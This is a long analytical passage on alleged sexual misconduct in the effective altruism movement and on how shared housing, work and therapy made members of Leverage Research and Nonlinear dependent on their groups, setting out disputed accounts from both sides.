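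One woman flew to Britain for a job interview arranged by an influential man whose role included finding promising students and steering them towards coveted jobs. She was surprised to learn that she would be staying in his home instead of a hotel, which meant she depended on him that night for both her career and a place to sleep. When she arrived, she says, he made a sexual remark about what he needed to do before seeing her. CEA's community health team, which deals with complaints in the movement, said soon afterwards that more information about this case would follow.

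Keerthana Gopalakrishnan had moved to San Francisco and made friends in the movement. She says that men at informal gatherings tried three times in one year to persuade her to join their polyamorous groups, and shamed or pressured her when she declined. People also made friends and professional contacts at these gatherings, so she would have had to give those up to avoid further approaches. When she wrote about the culture on the EA Forum, one commenter called her post bigoted against polyamorous people. Others were supportive, but she felt exposed and took the post down.

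Sonia Joseph was 22 and starting out in AI research when she was introduced to a prominent man in the field, nearly twice her age. She says that he argued sexual relationships between very young women and older men were a good way to pass on knowledge, and that she felt he was grooming her. Joseph has since moved away from effective altruism, partly because of how it treats women. She later compared the Bay Area's "hacker houses", where programmers and founders live together, to fraternity houses with billions in investors' money and no human resources department.

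TIME described one such house, run by a man and a woman, where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. In late 2021 the man's former girlfriend told the female co-leader that he had committed sexual misconduct. The co-leader, who alleges that he once climbed into her bed without her consent, told the other residents and recommended that he step down. Both women say the residents turned on the co-leader. The man denies both allegations. He says his former girlfriend raised hers only months after a messy breakup, and that the co-leader was using the accusations to keep control of the house.

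The residents discussed what to do in a shared document. One wrote that 1–10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and calculated a 27–96% chance that any of them was living with someone who had done something horrible. The arithmetic works for a group of 31 people, since 1 − 0.99³¹ is 27% and 1 − 0.9³¹ is 96%. But it gives the chance that at least one person in a group that large has committed assault, and the result would be the same if nobody had complained. The residents had to decide about one man after two women had made specific complaints, and the general rate of assault could only be a starting point.

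A resident then brought in a mediator known in the community for handling such cases. The co-leader recalls her saying that the worst outcome would be to destroy the man's career and that they should never go to the police. The mediator says her words have been misrepresented. She often advises against involving the police because it can retraumatize people. She says she believes all the women, and admits she didn't handle everything perfectly. She recommended that both leaders resign, because others had told her the co-leader was using the allegations to seize power, but only the man resigned.

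In a separate case, another woman made a complaint of sexual coercion against a man who was romantically involved with the same mediator. The mediator says she recommended a way forward but didn't consider this an official mediation. The woman says that soon afterwards friends began to break off contact with her in similarly worded messages.

Her account comes closest to the loss that the other women feared. Reporting a stranger to the police is hard, but it doesn't usually require a woman to persuade her housemates. In a shared house, the residents who assess a complaint live with both sides and may lose friends or their own rooms if the household breaks up, so they have reason to want the matter to go away quietly.

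### Are these cases typical?

Julia Wise, a long-serving community liaison at CEA, told TIME that there had certainly been cases of sexual harassment. She had received about 20 complaints a year over seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to much worse. But she asked how anyone could tell a problem with the movement from a problem with the Bay Area, or with sex and society in general. Some of the accused had attended an event years earlier and had had little to do with the movement since.

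Her colleagues answered the article case by case. They thought one of the accounts resembled an old public accusation against someone formerly in the rationalist community. That person had been a critic of effective altruism for some time, and CEA had kept the person out of its events for almost five years. Her colleagues had known of concerns about the San Francisco house for about a year and had decided not to admit the male co-leader to future conferences. They had never referred anyone to the mediator. Two of the other cases were new to them.

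EA Forum members disagreed about what to conclude. One argued that most movements have had such cases and that there was little evidence this one was worse. Another replied that someone who raised a concern and was told that abuse happens everywhere would leave at once. Others named features that could plausibly raise the risk, including a young, mostly male membership, shared housing, drug use, and funding that passes directly between members.

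The available numbers can't yet show how common misconduct is. Twenty complaints compared with the roughly 6,000 people who attended the movement's main conferences in 2022 would be one for every 300. But some people attended more than once, many members attended none, and a woman who fears for her career may never complain. The accounts of the seven women in TIME are good evidence that reporting misconduct harmed some people, however common the misconduct was. Knowing that other subcultures have the same problem isn't much comfort to someone deciding whether to report a housemate.

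### Julia Wise's guidance and the policies that followed

Wise had written about unequal power in the movement in June 2022, some months before these complaints became public. She pointed out that people can have power over others in many ways besides being their boss. They may know a grantmaker who listens to them, or be able to get others into an office or a party. People under about 25 often give older members' opinions extra weight and find it harder to say that they are uncomfortable. Someone can also keep influence over a person who once looked up to them, even after the two are formally equals.

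People with this power often don't notice it. Wise gave the example of a senior woman who hugged everyone at work and realized only much later that a junior colleague probably disliked it. A junior person may agree to a favour that burdens her far more than the person asking would guess. She is also often right to think that people at a social lunch are assessing her as a possible employee. Wise suggested that senior people ask juniors for their opinions before giving their own, make requests easy to refuse, and show what they have changed in response to criticism.

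Wise has a partner in the movement and values that, but she warned that a junior partner may find it harder to set limits or to leave. She advised couples to discuss early on whether the relationship would stop either of them from working somewhere or applying for a grant. In polyamorous relationships, some people also feel unable to seek money from their partner's partner. Wise offered to pass on criticism anonymously for anyone who feared that voicing it openly would put a job or a grant at risk.

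This is sensible advice, and the last offer lowers the risk of speaking up. But the rest depends on powerful people seeing that it applies to them, and a man who thinks his invitations are harmless will not see himself in the part about pressure. An organization can at least require a grantmaker to withdraw from a decision about a partner, but nobody has the authority to set such a rule for a house full of friends.

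CEA had already begun a project on the experiences of women, non-binary and trans people in December 2022. Low, Oak and Grabowski (2023) said in *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women* that it was partly a response to sad posts by women on the Forum. The team interviewed members, reviewed research on other communities and sent recommendations to organizations and local groups. The team said bureaucratic reasons had delayed a public version. CEA also requested a survey on harassment. The researcher David Moss announced it in December 2023 in a post that The Nonlinear Library preserves as audio.

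The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) now offers mostly advice. *Our writing & resources* lists three contact people for problems in the community, and guidance on whistleblowing and on conflicts of interest among grantmakers, both from November 2023. A guide to checking out a job or internship followed in 2024, and resources for local groups in 2025. Wise is still one of the contact people and published new material for group organizers in April 2026. CEA can bar someone from its own events, as it did with the co-leader in San Francisco, but it can't evict him or find a room for a woman who wants to leave.

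### Somewhere else to go

Brennan quotes Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many people from troubled groups, on why the same organization can be good for one member and terrible for another. Van Nostrand says a major difference is whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. "There isn't a substitute for a good BATNA," she adds, using the negotiation term for the best alternative if talks fail. By this account, the people with the worst alternatives are in the most danger. Brennan found that many members of dysfunctional groups were ill, out of work or barely able to pay Bay Area rents. Transgender people were especially common among them, often because their families had cut them off and the group accepted them.

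Brennan therefore advises people to keep work, housing and therapy separate, to have several friends who aren't rationalists, and to be cautious about groups that demand a lot of them if they have nowhere else to go. Someone whose employer also provides her housing and therapy, as Leverage Research did for some of its staff, has nobody neutral to ask whether she is being unreasonable.

But the people who most need this advice find it hardest to follow. A separate room costs more than a shared one, and a person whose family has thrown her out can't simply decide to have somewhere else to go. Blume had no job and few friends when the house took him in, and living there helped him a great deal. If he had followed the last piece of advice strictly, he might have stayed away.

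Brennan also suggests looking at how a group spends its days. Asked about daily life, people from Benton House talked about learning to drive, writing LessWrong posts, playing games that tested their judgement and, in one case, scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. People in or close to the troubled groups remembered endless discussions of one another's psychology, including tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip was a sign of future betrayal. Practical work helps members find out when they are wrong and often teaches them a skill they can use elsewhere. How the groups spent their time explains the difference between them at least as well as housing does, though the two are hard to separate because long arguments are much easier to have with someone you live with.

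Most interviewees also insisted that their group's beliefs had done the main damage and that isolation had only made it worse. They may be right about their own lives. Brennan recommends that members who come to doubt such a belief check it with someone they didn't meet through the group. Brennan also asks outsiders to stay friends with people in a troubled group and not make them defend it at every party. Otherwise those people stop coming, and the group becomes their only company.

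One interviewee blamed established rationalists for making newcomers easy prey. This person said that in the early years the community helped struggling members learn skills and become independent. Once those members had jobs and stable lives, they wanted to spend time with others like themselves and "pulled the ladder up behind them". Brennan isn't sure this is right. The early community had failures as well as successes, and today's community gives a lot of support to people who are traumatized, neurodivergent or transgender, though it also fails many.

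The 2009 advertisement has evidence for both sides. Salamon encouraged people who doubted themselves, and when an 18-year-old who had dropped out of high school asked how to become useful, she told him to email her and suggested learning to program, partly because it pays. But she was also looking for capable people who could get things done, and the house had room for perhaps fifteen. A community of that size could get to know everyone who turned up. The later community attracted far more people than it had jobs or rooms for, so even if its members were just as generous, a much smaller share of newcomers would have got the help that Blume did.

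## Leverage Research: work, home, therapy and friends from one organization

Benton House fed and housed Mike Blume while he learned a trade he could practise anywhere. Leverage Research, in Oakland, also housed many of its members, and gave them a salary, a kind of therapy and most of their friends.

The philosopher Geoff Anders founded Leverage in 2011 and ran it in its original form until 2019. He thought the main obstacle to solving the world's worst problems was a poor understanding of human behaviour, not a lack of money or technology. In *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (2026), the journalist Lydia Laurenson describes a chart of his plan, with about ten boxes running from "Answer all philosophical questions" to "Improve the world as much as possible." Members studied psychology and how societies hold together, and experimented largely on themselves.

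Leverage drew on the same people and money as the AI safety groups, although AI was not its main subject. Most members concluded early on that nobody could work on AI safely. Jaan Tallinn, a software billionaire and early funder of effective altruism, gave Leverage its first $100,000, and the investor Peter Thiel added hundreds of thousands more. In 2013 Leverage hosted the movement's first community conference in its own house. Nevin Freeman, its fifth employee, had been a visiting fellow at MIRI and was giving half his salary to people working on AI. After meeting Anders, he gave him the money instead, and then joined. Emily Crotteau discovered the rationalists through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Several EA organizations tried to hire her in 2015, and she chose Leverage because she thought it was the most intellectually disciplined.

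### Living in the building

By 2014 Leverage occupied a four-storey apartment building beside Lake Merritt. Members called the building 454, after its street number. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (2021), an anonymous LessWrong post, estimates that perhaps half the members lived there. Its author had made friends with a few members between 2016 and 2018, and showed the post to at least three former members. The post says that nobody had to live in the building, but that Leverage encouraged it, particularly for newcomers. One former employee, who looks back on Leverage fondly, felt no pressure to live there. This person took a room to make it easier to relocate from the East Coast and moved out soon afterwards, and nobody seemed to mind.

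Brennan writes that living together looked like a reasonable way to save money. It became a problem when a resident wanted to leave her job, because she would lose her room as well as her salary. Laurenson adds that Leverage's leaders controlled the buildings where many members lived, and that members from abroad had visas that depended on their jobs. A member in both situations who lost her job could also lose her home and her right to stay in the country.

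James Dama, a physicist, left academia in New York and moved across the country in 2017 to join Leverage's new start-up incubator, which soon fell apart. An ordinary company would probably have left him looking for another job, but Leverage let him keep his room and work full time in the psychology programme, which he expected to be temporary. Brennan found that Leverage disliked firing people and moved them to other groups when a programme closed or they fitted in badly. This was generous, but it kept some people there who were suffering or hurting others.

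Leverage also took care of meals, transport and members' mail. Cathleen, the head of operations, did much of this work, and her colleagues relied on her for things as small as clearing up a broken glass. The arrangement gave researchers more time for research, but Brennan reports that some of them found themselves helpless after they left. People can learn to cook and pay bills quickly, but those who have just lost a job, a home and a circle of friends have to learn at a bad time.

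### Friends and partners from work

Members sang sea shanties, put on plays, played paintball and went out to eat at two in the morning. Crotteau remembers the early years as "very, very idyllic." Someone who visited for a couple of months in 2014 recalled people working about 80 hours a week, in a comment on *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, a LessWrong page about a former researcher's essay. With eight hours' sleep a night, that leaves 32 hours a week, or about four and a half a day, for meals, chores and social life. Old friends across the bay would be harder to see than colleagues down the hall, even if nobody at Leverage objected to outside friends.

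Members also dated one another. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who became Leverage's spokesperson in 2019, confirmed that Anders had been in three long-term, consensual relationships with women employed by Leverage or its affiliates, and that Leverage had no policy on who could date whom. The anonymous poster almost regretted mentioning these relationships, thinking they gave readers an unfairly bad impression. A defender pointed out that one of the women was already in a relationship with Anders when she applied, and that the hiring committee knew.

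In April 2018 an employee who was seeing Anders discovered he had secretly begun a romance with another colleague. Anders told Laurenson this was the worst thing he had done. Many members believed his romantic choices also affected who got Leverage's resources. Even if they were wrong, anyone who complained about a budget risked seeming to comment on the director's relationships.

### The trainer's two jobs

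Anders had developed Connection Theory, the idea that people act on their beliefs about how to achieve a few basic goals. Charting was a practice based on this theory, in which a member and a colleague drew boxes and arrows linking something the member did to the beliefs behind it. If they found a mistaken belief and the member gave it up, the behaviour was supposed to change. Freeman charted his discomfort around strangers and traced it to ideas about which people society considers creepy. He felt waves of relaxation as he let go of these ideas, and afterwards he was noticeably less anxious in public.

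According to *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, Leverage expected everyone on its payroll to have such sessions with a "trainer", who was roughly a manager and a therapist combined. The trainer judged a member's work and also helped her change her mind about things. This would make it very hard to discuss doubts about Leverage. A member who told her trainer that she was losing faith in the organization would be telling someone with power over her job. The trainer might also treat her criticism of Leverage as a problem to fix in her, and look for the hidden belief that had caused her loss of faith.

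Leverage disputes this description. Hesketh-Rowe said charting and debugging were never compulsory. The contented former employee said trainers did not assess performance or decide pay. They had switched trainers several times and avoided some entirely, but added that two smaller groups may have expected their members to train each other. Another commenter thought the sessions were officially optional but that individual trainers strongly expected them.

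The last version fits best with what Leverage told its recruits. Leverage warned in its handbook that everyone who joined should expect self-improvement to bring "serious emotional challenges", and recruiters listed side effects including severe depression and paranoia. Leverage deserves credit for the warning, but someone who has accepted it and moved across the country will find it awkward to decline the sessions, even if they aren't required.

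Cathleen, who wrote the longest defence of Leverage, had a bad experience of this kind herself. She says her trainers came to believe something negative about her mind, which they hinted at but never explained. Close friends and colleagues began to exclude her, and she could not respond to a judgement that nobody would state. An ordinary employee can read a bad appraisal, and her therapist doesn't discuss her with the people she eats dinner with. Leverage said it kept one-to-one sessions confidential, but it could not easily stop a trainer's opinion of someone from affecting how the trainer treated her outside those sessions.

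The trainers were often distressed too. Brennan describes groups in which a trainer might break someone down in a six-hour session, then lie awake with panic attacks caused by a session she had undergone herself. Brennan's interviewees insisted that no single person was to blame. If so, a member who wanted to complain had nobody obvious to complain about, and had probably done the same thing to someone else.

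### What members could say outside

Members signed an agreement about information. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* says the agreement prohibited publishing almost anything, and describes a stern reprimand for someone who had started a personal blog on unrelated subjects. Hesketh-Rowe replied that members needed permission to publish longer pieces online from 2012 to 2016, that Leverage usually gave it, and that from 2016 they could write freely about anything unrelated to their work. Anders could not recall refusing permission for ordinary personal material. The contented former employee found the agreement less strict than those at normal companies, and talked about the work with two outside partners and a counsellor.

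Both descriptions may be accurate, since the rules changed and the blogger may have broken the earlier ones. But a record of approving most requests doesn't show how many people never asked, and a member who wanted to publish a doubt about Leverage would have had to submit it to Leverage first.

When Leverage broke up, an agreement discouraged those leaving from speaking badly of it. Leverage later published the terms and explained that it had meant people to enforce them socially more than legally. Many members' closest friends were other former members, so losing those friends could be a worse penalty than a legal threat.

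The visitor from 2014 had no job or room at Leverage to lose. In 2018 this person wrote a critical post giving some basic facts about Leverage, but kept it anonymous to avoid trouble with friends who had become more involved. After commenting openly in 2021, the visitor was told by email that Anders had guessed who wrote the earlier post, and then admitted to writing it.

### The only plan that could work

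The anonymous post also claims that members saw Leverage as the only group with a real chance of saving the world, and that they meant to gain power and eventually take over the government of the United States or the world. The visitor similarly remembered people there planning to study psychology until they could turn themselves into figures like Elon Musk, and then take over. The contented former employee rejected this, saying that by the time they joined, the stated aim was to improve the world through social science and training. Nobody pressed the employee to think that other organizations would fail, and the employee kept donating to outside charities.

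Members could evidently believe either version, and the first would have made leaving much harder. A member who believed that only Leverage could save the world would expect to find no sense of purpose elsewhere, so its outside value in the formula for the cost of dissent would be zero. She could find another job, but she would see taking it as giving up on everyone else. Believing that Leverage had superior methods had a similar effect on therapy, because it made ordinary therapists look like amateurs.

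### Two people who objected in 2018

In 2017 a visiting practitioner introduced Leverage's psychology researchers to "bodywork", in which one person usually touched another lightly to bring up buried feelings and ideas. Dama had joined partly because a demonstration seemed to cure his dependence on caffeine. But by 2018 people were screaming, convulsing or needing days to recover. Crotteau, considered the most gifted practitioner, called a meeting on July 4 to discuss safety. She had listed headaches, fever, fear and an inability to be around people. Colleagues added panic attacks and paralysis, and she recommended slowing down.

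Anders rebuked her soon afterwards. Crotteau says he told her she had made people less willing to experiment. Anders says he believed she and her friends were trying to monopolize bodywork. Laurenson says Anders was also under pressure because he had promised Thiel in 2017 that Leverage would find or create ten "masters", people who excelled at some discipline, within three years, and bodywork was a quick way to impress funders.

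Crotteau considered leaving. "I was thinking, it's probably gonna get really bad," she told Laurenson. Her own judgement favoured going, but she stayed out of friendship, because she would not leave her colleagues to face that. Several other members said they had done things they thought psychologically dangerous out of care for one another. Hirschman expected people who stay to have some hope of improving an organization, but Crotteau had already tried and had little reason to expect a better response the second time.

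Later that year, many members became afraid of "intention objects", their term for harmful things in the mind that seemed to have a will of their own. Some members called them demons, and some believed they could spread from one person to another. Tee Barnett had co-founded an EA organization in Vancouver before he joined in 2018. His working group told him that he was unknowingly picking up objects and passing them on, and asked him to stop seeing a good friend. He refused and left the group.

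Barnett compares the dispute to one between a person who believes in germs and a sick friend who doesn't. The believer keeps away for what seems a good reason, and the friend is baffled. But a doctor can test for an infection, while Barnett's colleagues claimed to sense the objects whether or not he could sense them. Freeman asked members to test a related claim, that they could read information from one another at a distance, by saying whether someone was standing behind a wall. They offered him other examples, but he could always think of an ordinary way they might have known. Without a test, the group could treat any friend as a source of infection, and the friend could not disprove it.

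Dama also lost two people outside Leverage that year, though nobody told him to drop them. Both connected him to a life he could have returned to. While he was going through bodywork and trying to make sense of what might have been memories of childhood abuse, he had panic attacks and sudden rages. He broke up with his long-term girlfriend, who worked elsewhere and whom he had hoped to marry. He also sent his former doctoral adviser a reply he calls unhinged, and heard nothing back.

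### The end of the organization, and Zoe Curzi's essay

On June 30, 2019, Anders called everyone together and told them that the organization no longer worked. He cried as he took down the staff photographs that had shown who worked with whom. Crotteau thought he was announcing a reorganization. Many people did not believe it was over until they had to return their keys and stop using the gym. Nearly everyone lost their place at once, including those who had agreed with everything, whereas most of the cases so far concern what a person might lose by objecting.

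In October 2021, Zoe Curzi, a former Leverage researcher, published an essay of more than 8,000 words about her time there. She wrote that she had spent many months in "near constant terror at being mentally invaded." For months, she prayed for hours most nights to get rid of demons she felt she had caught from other members. She knew this would sound insane and agreed that it was, but said the effects had been real to her. She also recognized many of her symptoms in a published list of after-effects of leaving a cult.

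Former colleagues told Laurenson they supported Curzi, and some were grateful to her for speaking first. Many also thought she had described other people inaccurately. Someone from Curzi's working group respected her experience but said many of her specific claims were the opposite of what they felt had happened. Curzi declined to be interviewed. Her essay is strong evidence of what she feared, but weaker evidence of what her colleagues were doing.

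An unsigned account, *Post-Leverage Effects in More Detail*, describes the writer's life after she left Leverage in 2019. The names of former leaders and friends made her panic. She slept badly, was exhausted for at least six months, and went home to her family for three months. Her mother said that she didn't smile or laugh for the first two months. When she finally did, her mother cried with relief. When she told people she might have been in a cult, some replied that they loved documentaries about cults.

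Her training at Leverage made it hard for her to get help. At first she thought any therapist without Leverage's tools must be a fraud, and sessions brought back memories of her trainers. It took her about a year to get through a session without feeling intensely detached from herself. The first therapist who made any progress with her admitted to having a personal point of view and asked her to trust her own perceptions. She also kept trying to debug herself. Because she had trained with people she considered the best in the world, she assumed that any pain she still felt was her own fault. She also treated her partner as someone to fix, which she deeply regrets.

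The cost formula assumes that a person can use whatever is available outside the group. This writer had a partner, a loving mother and many therapists in her city, but for a year she could make little use of the therapists. An estimate of how hard it is to leave a group has to consider both whether alternatives exist and whether members still trust them.

### Cathleen's defence and Leverage's own inquiry

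Cathleen replied to the criticism in December 2021 with a very long history of the organization. She thought its psychological research had made important discoveries, and that anyone who explores the mind deeply should expect to find strange things. Outsiders who read the papers Leverage did publish saw little sign of such discoveries. Cathleen also wanted people to understand why talented colleagues had put up with long hours and missed family gatherings, instead of assuming that someone had duped them.

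Her account of the ending agrees with the critics more than her title, *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things*, might suggest. She describes how terrible the ending was for people who had relied on Leverage for their friends, livelihood, romantic prospects and reputation all at once. She advises leaders of ambitious projects to encourage members to visit their families, take classes and keep up with old friends. If most of a person's plans depend on one project, she argues, every conflict there threatens something they care about. By the time she wrote, only one other former member had contacted her just to ask how she was. Her criticism of Leverage's way of life is the most convincing because she spent years keeping it going and still believes in much of what Leverage tried to do.

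Hesketh-Rowe hadn't worked at the original Leverage. She found it plausible that some people had been badly hurt, especially near the end, and offered to talk to them privately. Leverage published the results of an internal inquiry in April 2022. It attributed many of the bad experiences to the difficulties of an unusual and emotionally intense project, and to the general hazards of psychological self-improvement.

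Crotteau and Dama took part in the inquiry hoping it would hold someone accountable, and now think it "whitewashed" what happened. Their complaint has some force. At a meeting in July 2018, Crotteau listed many of the injuries and asked people to slow down, and the director told her off for it. Self-improvement can be painful, but the harm that followed also came partly from a decision.

Laurenson's history gives both sides more space than the inquiry did, but she is close to several of the people in it. She says in *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'* that she became friends with former members in 2020. She gave a toast when Crotteau and Dama married in 2024, and she shares some of the group's spiritual interests. Professional fact-checkers checked the history. Oliver Habryka, who had interned at Leverage long before he ran the Lightcone Offices, thought almost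 everything in it was literally true but that it emphasized the wrong things. In his view, it made the collapse seem like nobody's fault and treated Curzi unfairly.

The accounts disagree most clearly about psychosis. Curzi believed that at least one person had suffered a psychotic break. The person she probably meant told Laurenson that this was wrong, and their boss remembered them working normally. Laurenson found little evidence of psychotic breaks and noted that nobody claimed a professional had diagnosed one. Habryka says several people clearly had them. The lack of a diagnosis is weak evidence against psychosis, because members mostly went to one another for therapy, but the person's own denial deserves weight.

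### Why some members were fine

Leverage's many small research groups did very different things. Freeman spent much of 2018 setting up a cryptocurrency company, Reserve, which he still runs. Its success depended on customers and investors who had never heard of Connection Theory. Members of other groups spent their days examining one another. Brennan's interviewees thought that groups with practical goals stayed healthier and that even members recognized the psychology groups as more cult-like.

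These groups kept their research secret from one another, so the healthier ones couldn't see what was going wrong elsewhere or tell anyone to stop. The secrecy also frightened people in the troubled groups, some of whom suspected other groups of sabotaging them, sometimes by using demons. Because the groups were so separate, people who had worked in the same building for years could honestly give opposite accounts of the organization.

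People's experiences also depended on when they were there. The 2014 visitor never heard anyone mention demons. Oliver Carefull, one of the first members, missed the worst period because he was away for several years recovering from cancer. He heard about it, went back anyway, and still works at Leverage, which is now much smaller and whose employees don't live together.

Having a life outside Leverage seems to have made a large difference too. The contented former employee had a home elsewhere, partners who didn't work at Leverage and a counsellor who didn't report to anyone there. When a trainer seemed wrong, this person could ask somebody with no stake in the answer. Barnett had already helped to build one organization before he refused to give up his friend. By late 2018, Dama's home, job and remaining girlfriend were all at Leverage, and the girlfriend was also his superior.

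Some of the causation may run the other way. A person who enjoys their job and sleeps well finds it easier to keep up with old friends, while someone in constant distress may drive them away, as Dama did. Crotteau's case also fits the theory poorly, because having somewhere else to go helps only people who are willing to leave their friends. She was capable and had turned down other employers three years earlier, but she stayed because of the people.

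Neither she nor Dama feels fully recovered. His panic attacks are still so severe that he can't drive and has trouble working. Both feel that their former colleagues abandoned them. Dama and many others from the psychology programme now make a living as private coaches, using what they learned at Leverage.

### How outsiders made it harder to leave

Rationalists and effective altruists gossiped about Leverage for years. One joking name for it was "Peter Thiel's MKUltra", after the CIA's illegal mind-control experiments. Brennan found that this hostility made members more isolated, because those who had to defend their employer at parties went to fewer of them.

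Members who otherwise disagree about Leverage support this. The contented former employee received hate mail, and said the worst part of working there was the hostility and the distance it created from people they respected. Cathleen felt that neighbouring organizations didn't want Leverage to hire people or have a platform. If so, outsiders also made leaving riskier, because a departing member would be looking for jobs and friends among people who distrusted her last employer.

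Contempt also distorted what outsiders heard about Leverage. When former members praised it, some rationalists took the praise as proof that these people were still brainwashed. The contented employee had therefore kept quiet for years, until a friend remarked that no former employee had ever defended Leverage under a critical post, and took this as agreement with the critics. The silence of people who would have defended Leverage made its critics look more united than they were, just as silent doubters did for the group at the imagined dinner on AI risk.

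But outsiders caused only part of the isolation. Members' long hours left little time for parties, and Hesketh-Rowe conceded that the information rules had made ordinary conversations with outsiders harder than Leverage intended. People also had good reason to warn others. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* was written because Anders was looking for money in a new field, where people had never heard about the organization's past.

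Laurenson herself benefited from a warning. In 2017 someone from Leverage told her that she was an "epic person" and interviewed her to find out why, which left her flattered and curious. Her boyfriend, who had grown up in Scientology, insisted that she stay away, and she did not get involved. The same warning would have been much harder to act on for someone already living at 454. She might have had more need of a dinner invitation from someone who would let her talk about something other than Leverage.

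## Nonlinear: employees who lived and travelled with their employers

At Nonlinear, two workers known as Alice and Chloe shared a house with their employers. The household moved to a new rental once or twice a month, usually in a country where they knew no locals. Leverage's members, by contrast, stayed in one city, where an outsider could still invite them to dinner.

Nonlinear supports work on AI safety and effective altruism. Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz, who are a couple, founded it in 2021, and Spartz's brother Drew works there. Woods had co-founded an effective altruism charity in 2013. Emerson Spartz had made his money from popular websites, starting with the Harry Potter fan site MuggleNet. Nonlinear's projects include writing prizes, emergency grants for charities that lost funding when FTX collapsed, and The Nonlinear Library, which turns forum posts into audio.

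Alice and Chloe are pseudonyms from *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, which Ben Pace published in September 2023. Nonlinear disputed much of it that December in a novel-length reply. Brennan, who later interviewed members of rationalist groups, read the whole reply and concluded that the two sides mostly agree on what happened but disagree about whether it was bad.

### Two conversations and a move

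Alice met Nonlinear at an EA Global conference, where she and Spartz talked for about four hours. After a video call with Woods, she moved in. She began travelling with the household in November 2021 and at first kept her old job, which she could do remotely. According to *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, the founders encouraged her to leave it, and she did after two months. Nonlinear says it simply invited her to travel and work alongside them because she seemed like a successful entrepreneur who shared their aims.

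Nobody established when Alice became an employee. Woods thought of herself as Alice's manager from the end of February, but Spartz thought Alice was working with them because she wanted to, and saw her $1,000 a month as a generous gift. The difference mattered to Alice because it is more awkward to ask for a larger gift than for a rise.

Chloe answered a job advertisement and started in January 2022. She ran Nonlinear's operations and was also a personal assistant to Woods and Spartz, cleaning, shopping and arranging trips. Both sides agree that the two workers had little experience of employment and therefore little sense of what was normal in a job.

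### One household for pay, lodging and company

Alice and Chloe each eventually received $1,000 a month, plus room, food and travel. The money came from Spartz's own funds, not from the nonprofit. Woods had said the package would be worth roughly $70,000 a year, though Alice and Chloe remember the figure as $75,000.

Nonlinear later published its accounts, and Brennan found that it had been on course to spend about that much on each of them. A third of the spending on Chloe was rent. Another quarter went on flights, a car, a laptop and a phone, most of which an ordinary employer would provide without counting them as pay. If the total is rounded to $72,000 a year, rent took $24,000 and the costs of doing the job took $18,000. Chloe was free to save or spend only $12,000, a sixth of the total.

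Someone who earns $72,000 in cash can rent a room after a quarrel with her housemates. One commenter on Brennan's review pointed out that living separately would have used up nearly all of the $1,000. Chloe could enjoy a villa by the sea while she worked for Nonlinear, but she couldn't save any of its value for the month after she left.

Nonlinear describes a job that many people would love. The household went surfing and hiking, sang around campfires and stayed in beautiful houses, with frequent visitors who worked on AI safety. Some young people would gladly accept low cash pay for that. But Alice and Chloe met these visitors through the founders, so the job provided most of their social contact as well as their income and housing.

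Brennan thinks the main trouble was that each of them was a friend, housemate, pupil and employee of the same people. Woods, as Alice's mentor, advised her to spend less time with locals and more with people who could increase her impact, and because they lived together, Woods could see whether she took the advice. Most people can keep their evening plans private from their boss, but Alice couldn't. When Alice worried about money, Woods, who was also responsible for her pay, treated it as anxiety and suggested ways to question the thought. That might have been good advice from someone who was only a friend.

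Chloe published her own statement a few days after Pace's post and warned that much of it would be hard to support with messages or documents. She describes having to negotiate for simple things. In Puerto Rico she needed to make three trips to a city half an hour away for a medical errand. She couldn't drive, taxis were hard to get, and she expected the founders to say that driving her wasn't worth their time. So she looked up tourist attractions there and mentioned that a shop sold Spartz's favourite breakfast cereal. Woods later described one of these trips as one of the group's coolest adventures.

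The founders taught her to drive. She was excited to learn, partly because a car would let her get away from the team when she needed to, but she couldn't get a licence in Puerto Rico and drove without one. Nonlinear says she was free to refuse and could have taken taxis at its expense. Brennan believes Woods didn't mean to pressure her, but thinks the employee had no realistic alternative in a job that involved regular driving.

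On St Martin, Chloe sometimes got so tired of seeing the same few people that she struggled to form sentences, and she took a day off to be alone. On one of those days, Spartz asked her to arrange a boat trip for seven people. She hadn't eaten when she got them to the ferry, and on the next island she searched for a vehicle for him while the others drank coffee. Nonlinear replied that this was about an hour's work on a trip she was meant to enjoy too, and that it never happened again. An hour's work is not much to ask of an assistant, but an assistant who lives with her boss has no obvious way to be off duty.

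### How Pace investigated

Pace, who had screened applicants for the Lightcone Offices, became curious when Woods applied to visit. The references she listed were positive or strongly positive, but other people warned him, and he investigated. He estimated in his post that this took 100 to 200 hours, and later put the total at about 320. He spoke to 10 to 15 people who had worked or dealt with Nonlinear, read messages and documents, and talked to the founders for three hours.

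Pace said at the top of *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* that he had deliberately looked for negative information. He suggested that readers first guess how bad the worst credible findings about an organization would be after such a search, then change their minds only as far as the actual findings differed from that guess. One commenter who tried this expected that the search, for an organization that was odd but basically fine, would produce a vague impression of abuse and sources who feared retaliation but could point to no concrete threat. The post seemed much worse than that. After Nonlinear replied, the commenter decided that the most serious specific claims were probably false and that what remained was close to the original guess. Pace's method can correct for a one-sided search, but not for errors in the findings.

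Pace was 85% confident that Alice and Chloe depended on their bosses more than employees did at any other organization he knew of in the field, apart from some at FTX. He was equally confident that they had unusually good reason to fear retaliation, though he left Leverage out of that comparison.

Nonlinear answered that these were two unhappy people out of 21 who had worked for it. Brennan could confirm at least 12 to 14, and found the number depends on whether volunteers and short-term contractors are counted. But most of the others worked remotely, and by Pace's count, Alice and Chloe were the only employees who had lived with the founders. Both say it was one of the worst experiences of their lives.

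### What the documents settle

Pace relied on interviews, messages and some of Alice's bank records. Nonlinear published screenshots, interview transcripts, a work contract and its accounts. The most disputed points look like this:

| Subject | Pace's report | Nonlinear's reply | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living apart | Alice and Chloe were not able to live apart from the founders | Alice spent a month with her family and several weeks in flats belonging to FTX | Alice did live elsewhere for a time. Both workers say Nonlinear refused to pay for a separate rental, and Woods hasn't disputed this |
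| Partners and family | The founders advised against spending time with "low value people", including relatives and partners | Chloe's boyfriend lived with the group for two of her five months, and Woods encouraged calls home | Neither was cut off, but the founders discouraged Alice from a family visit that clashed with important guests |
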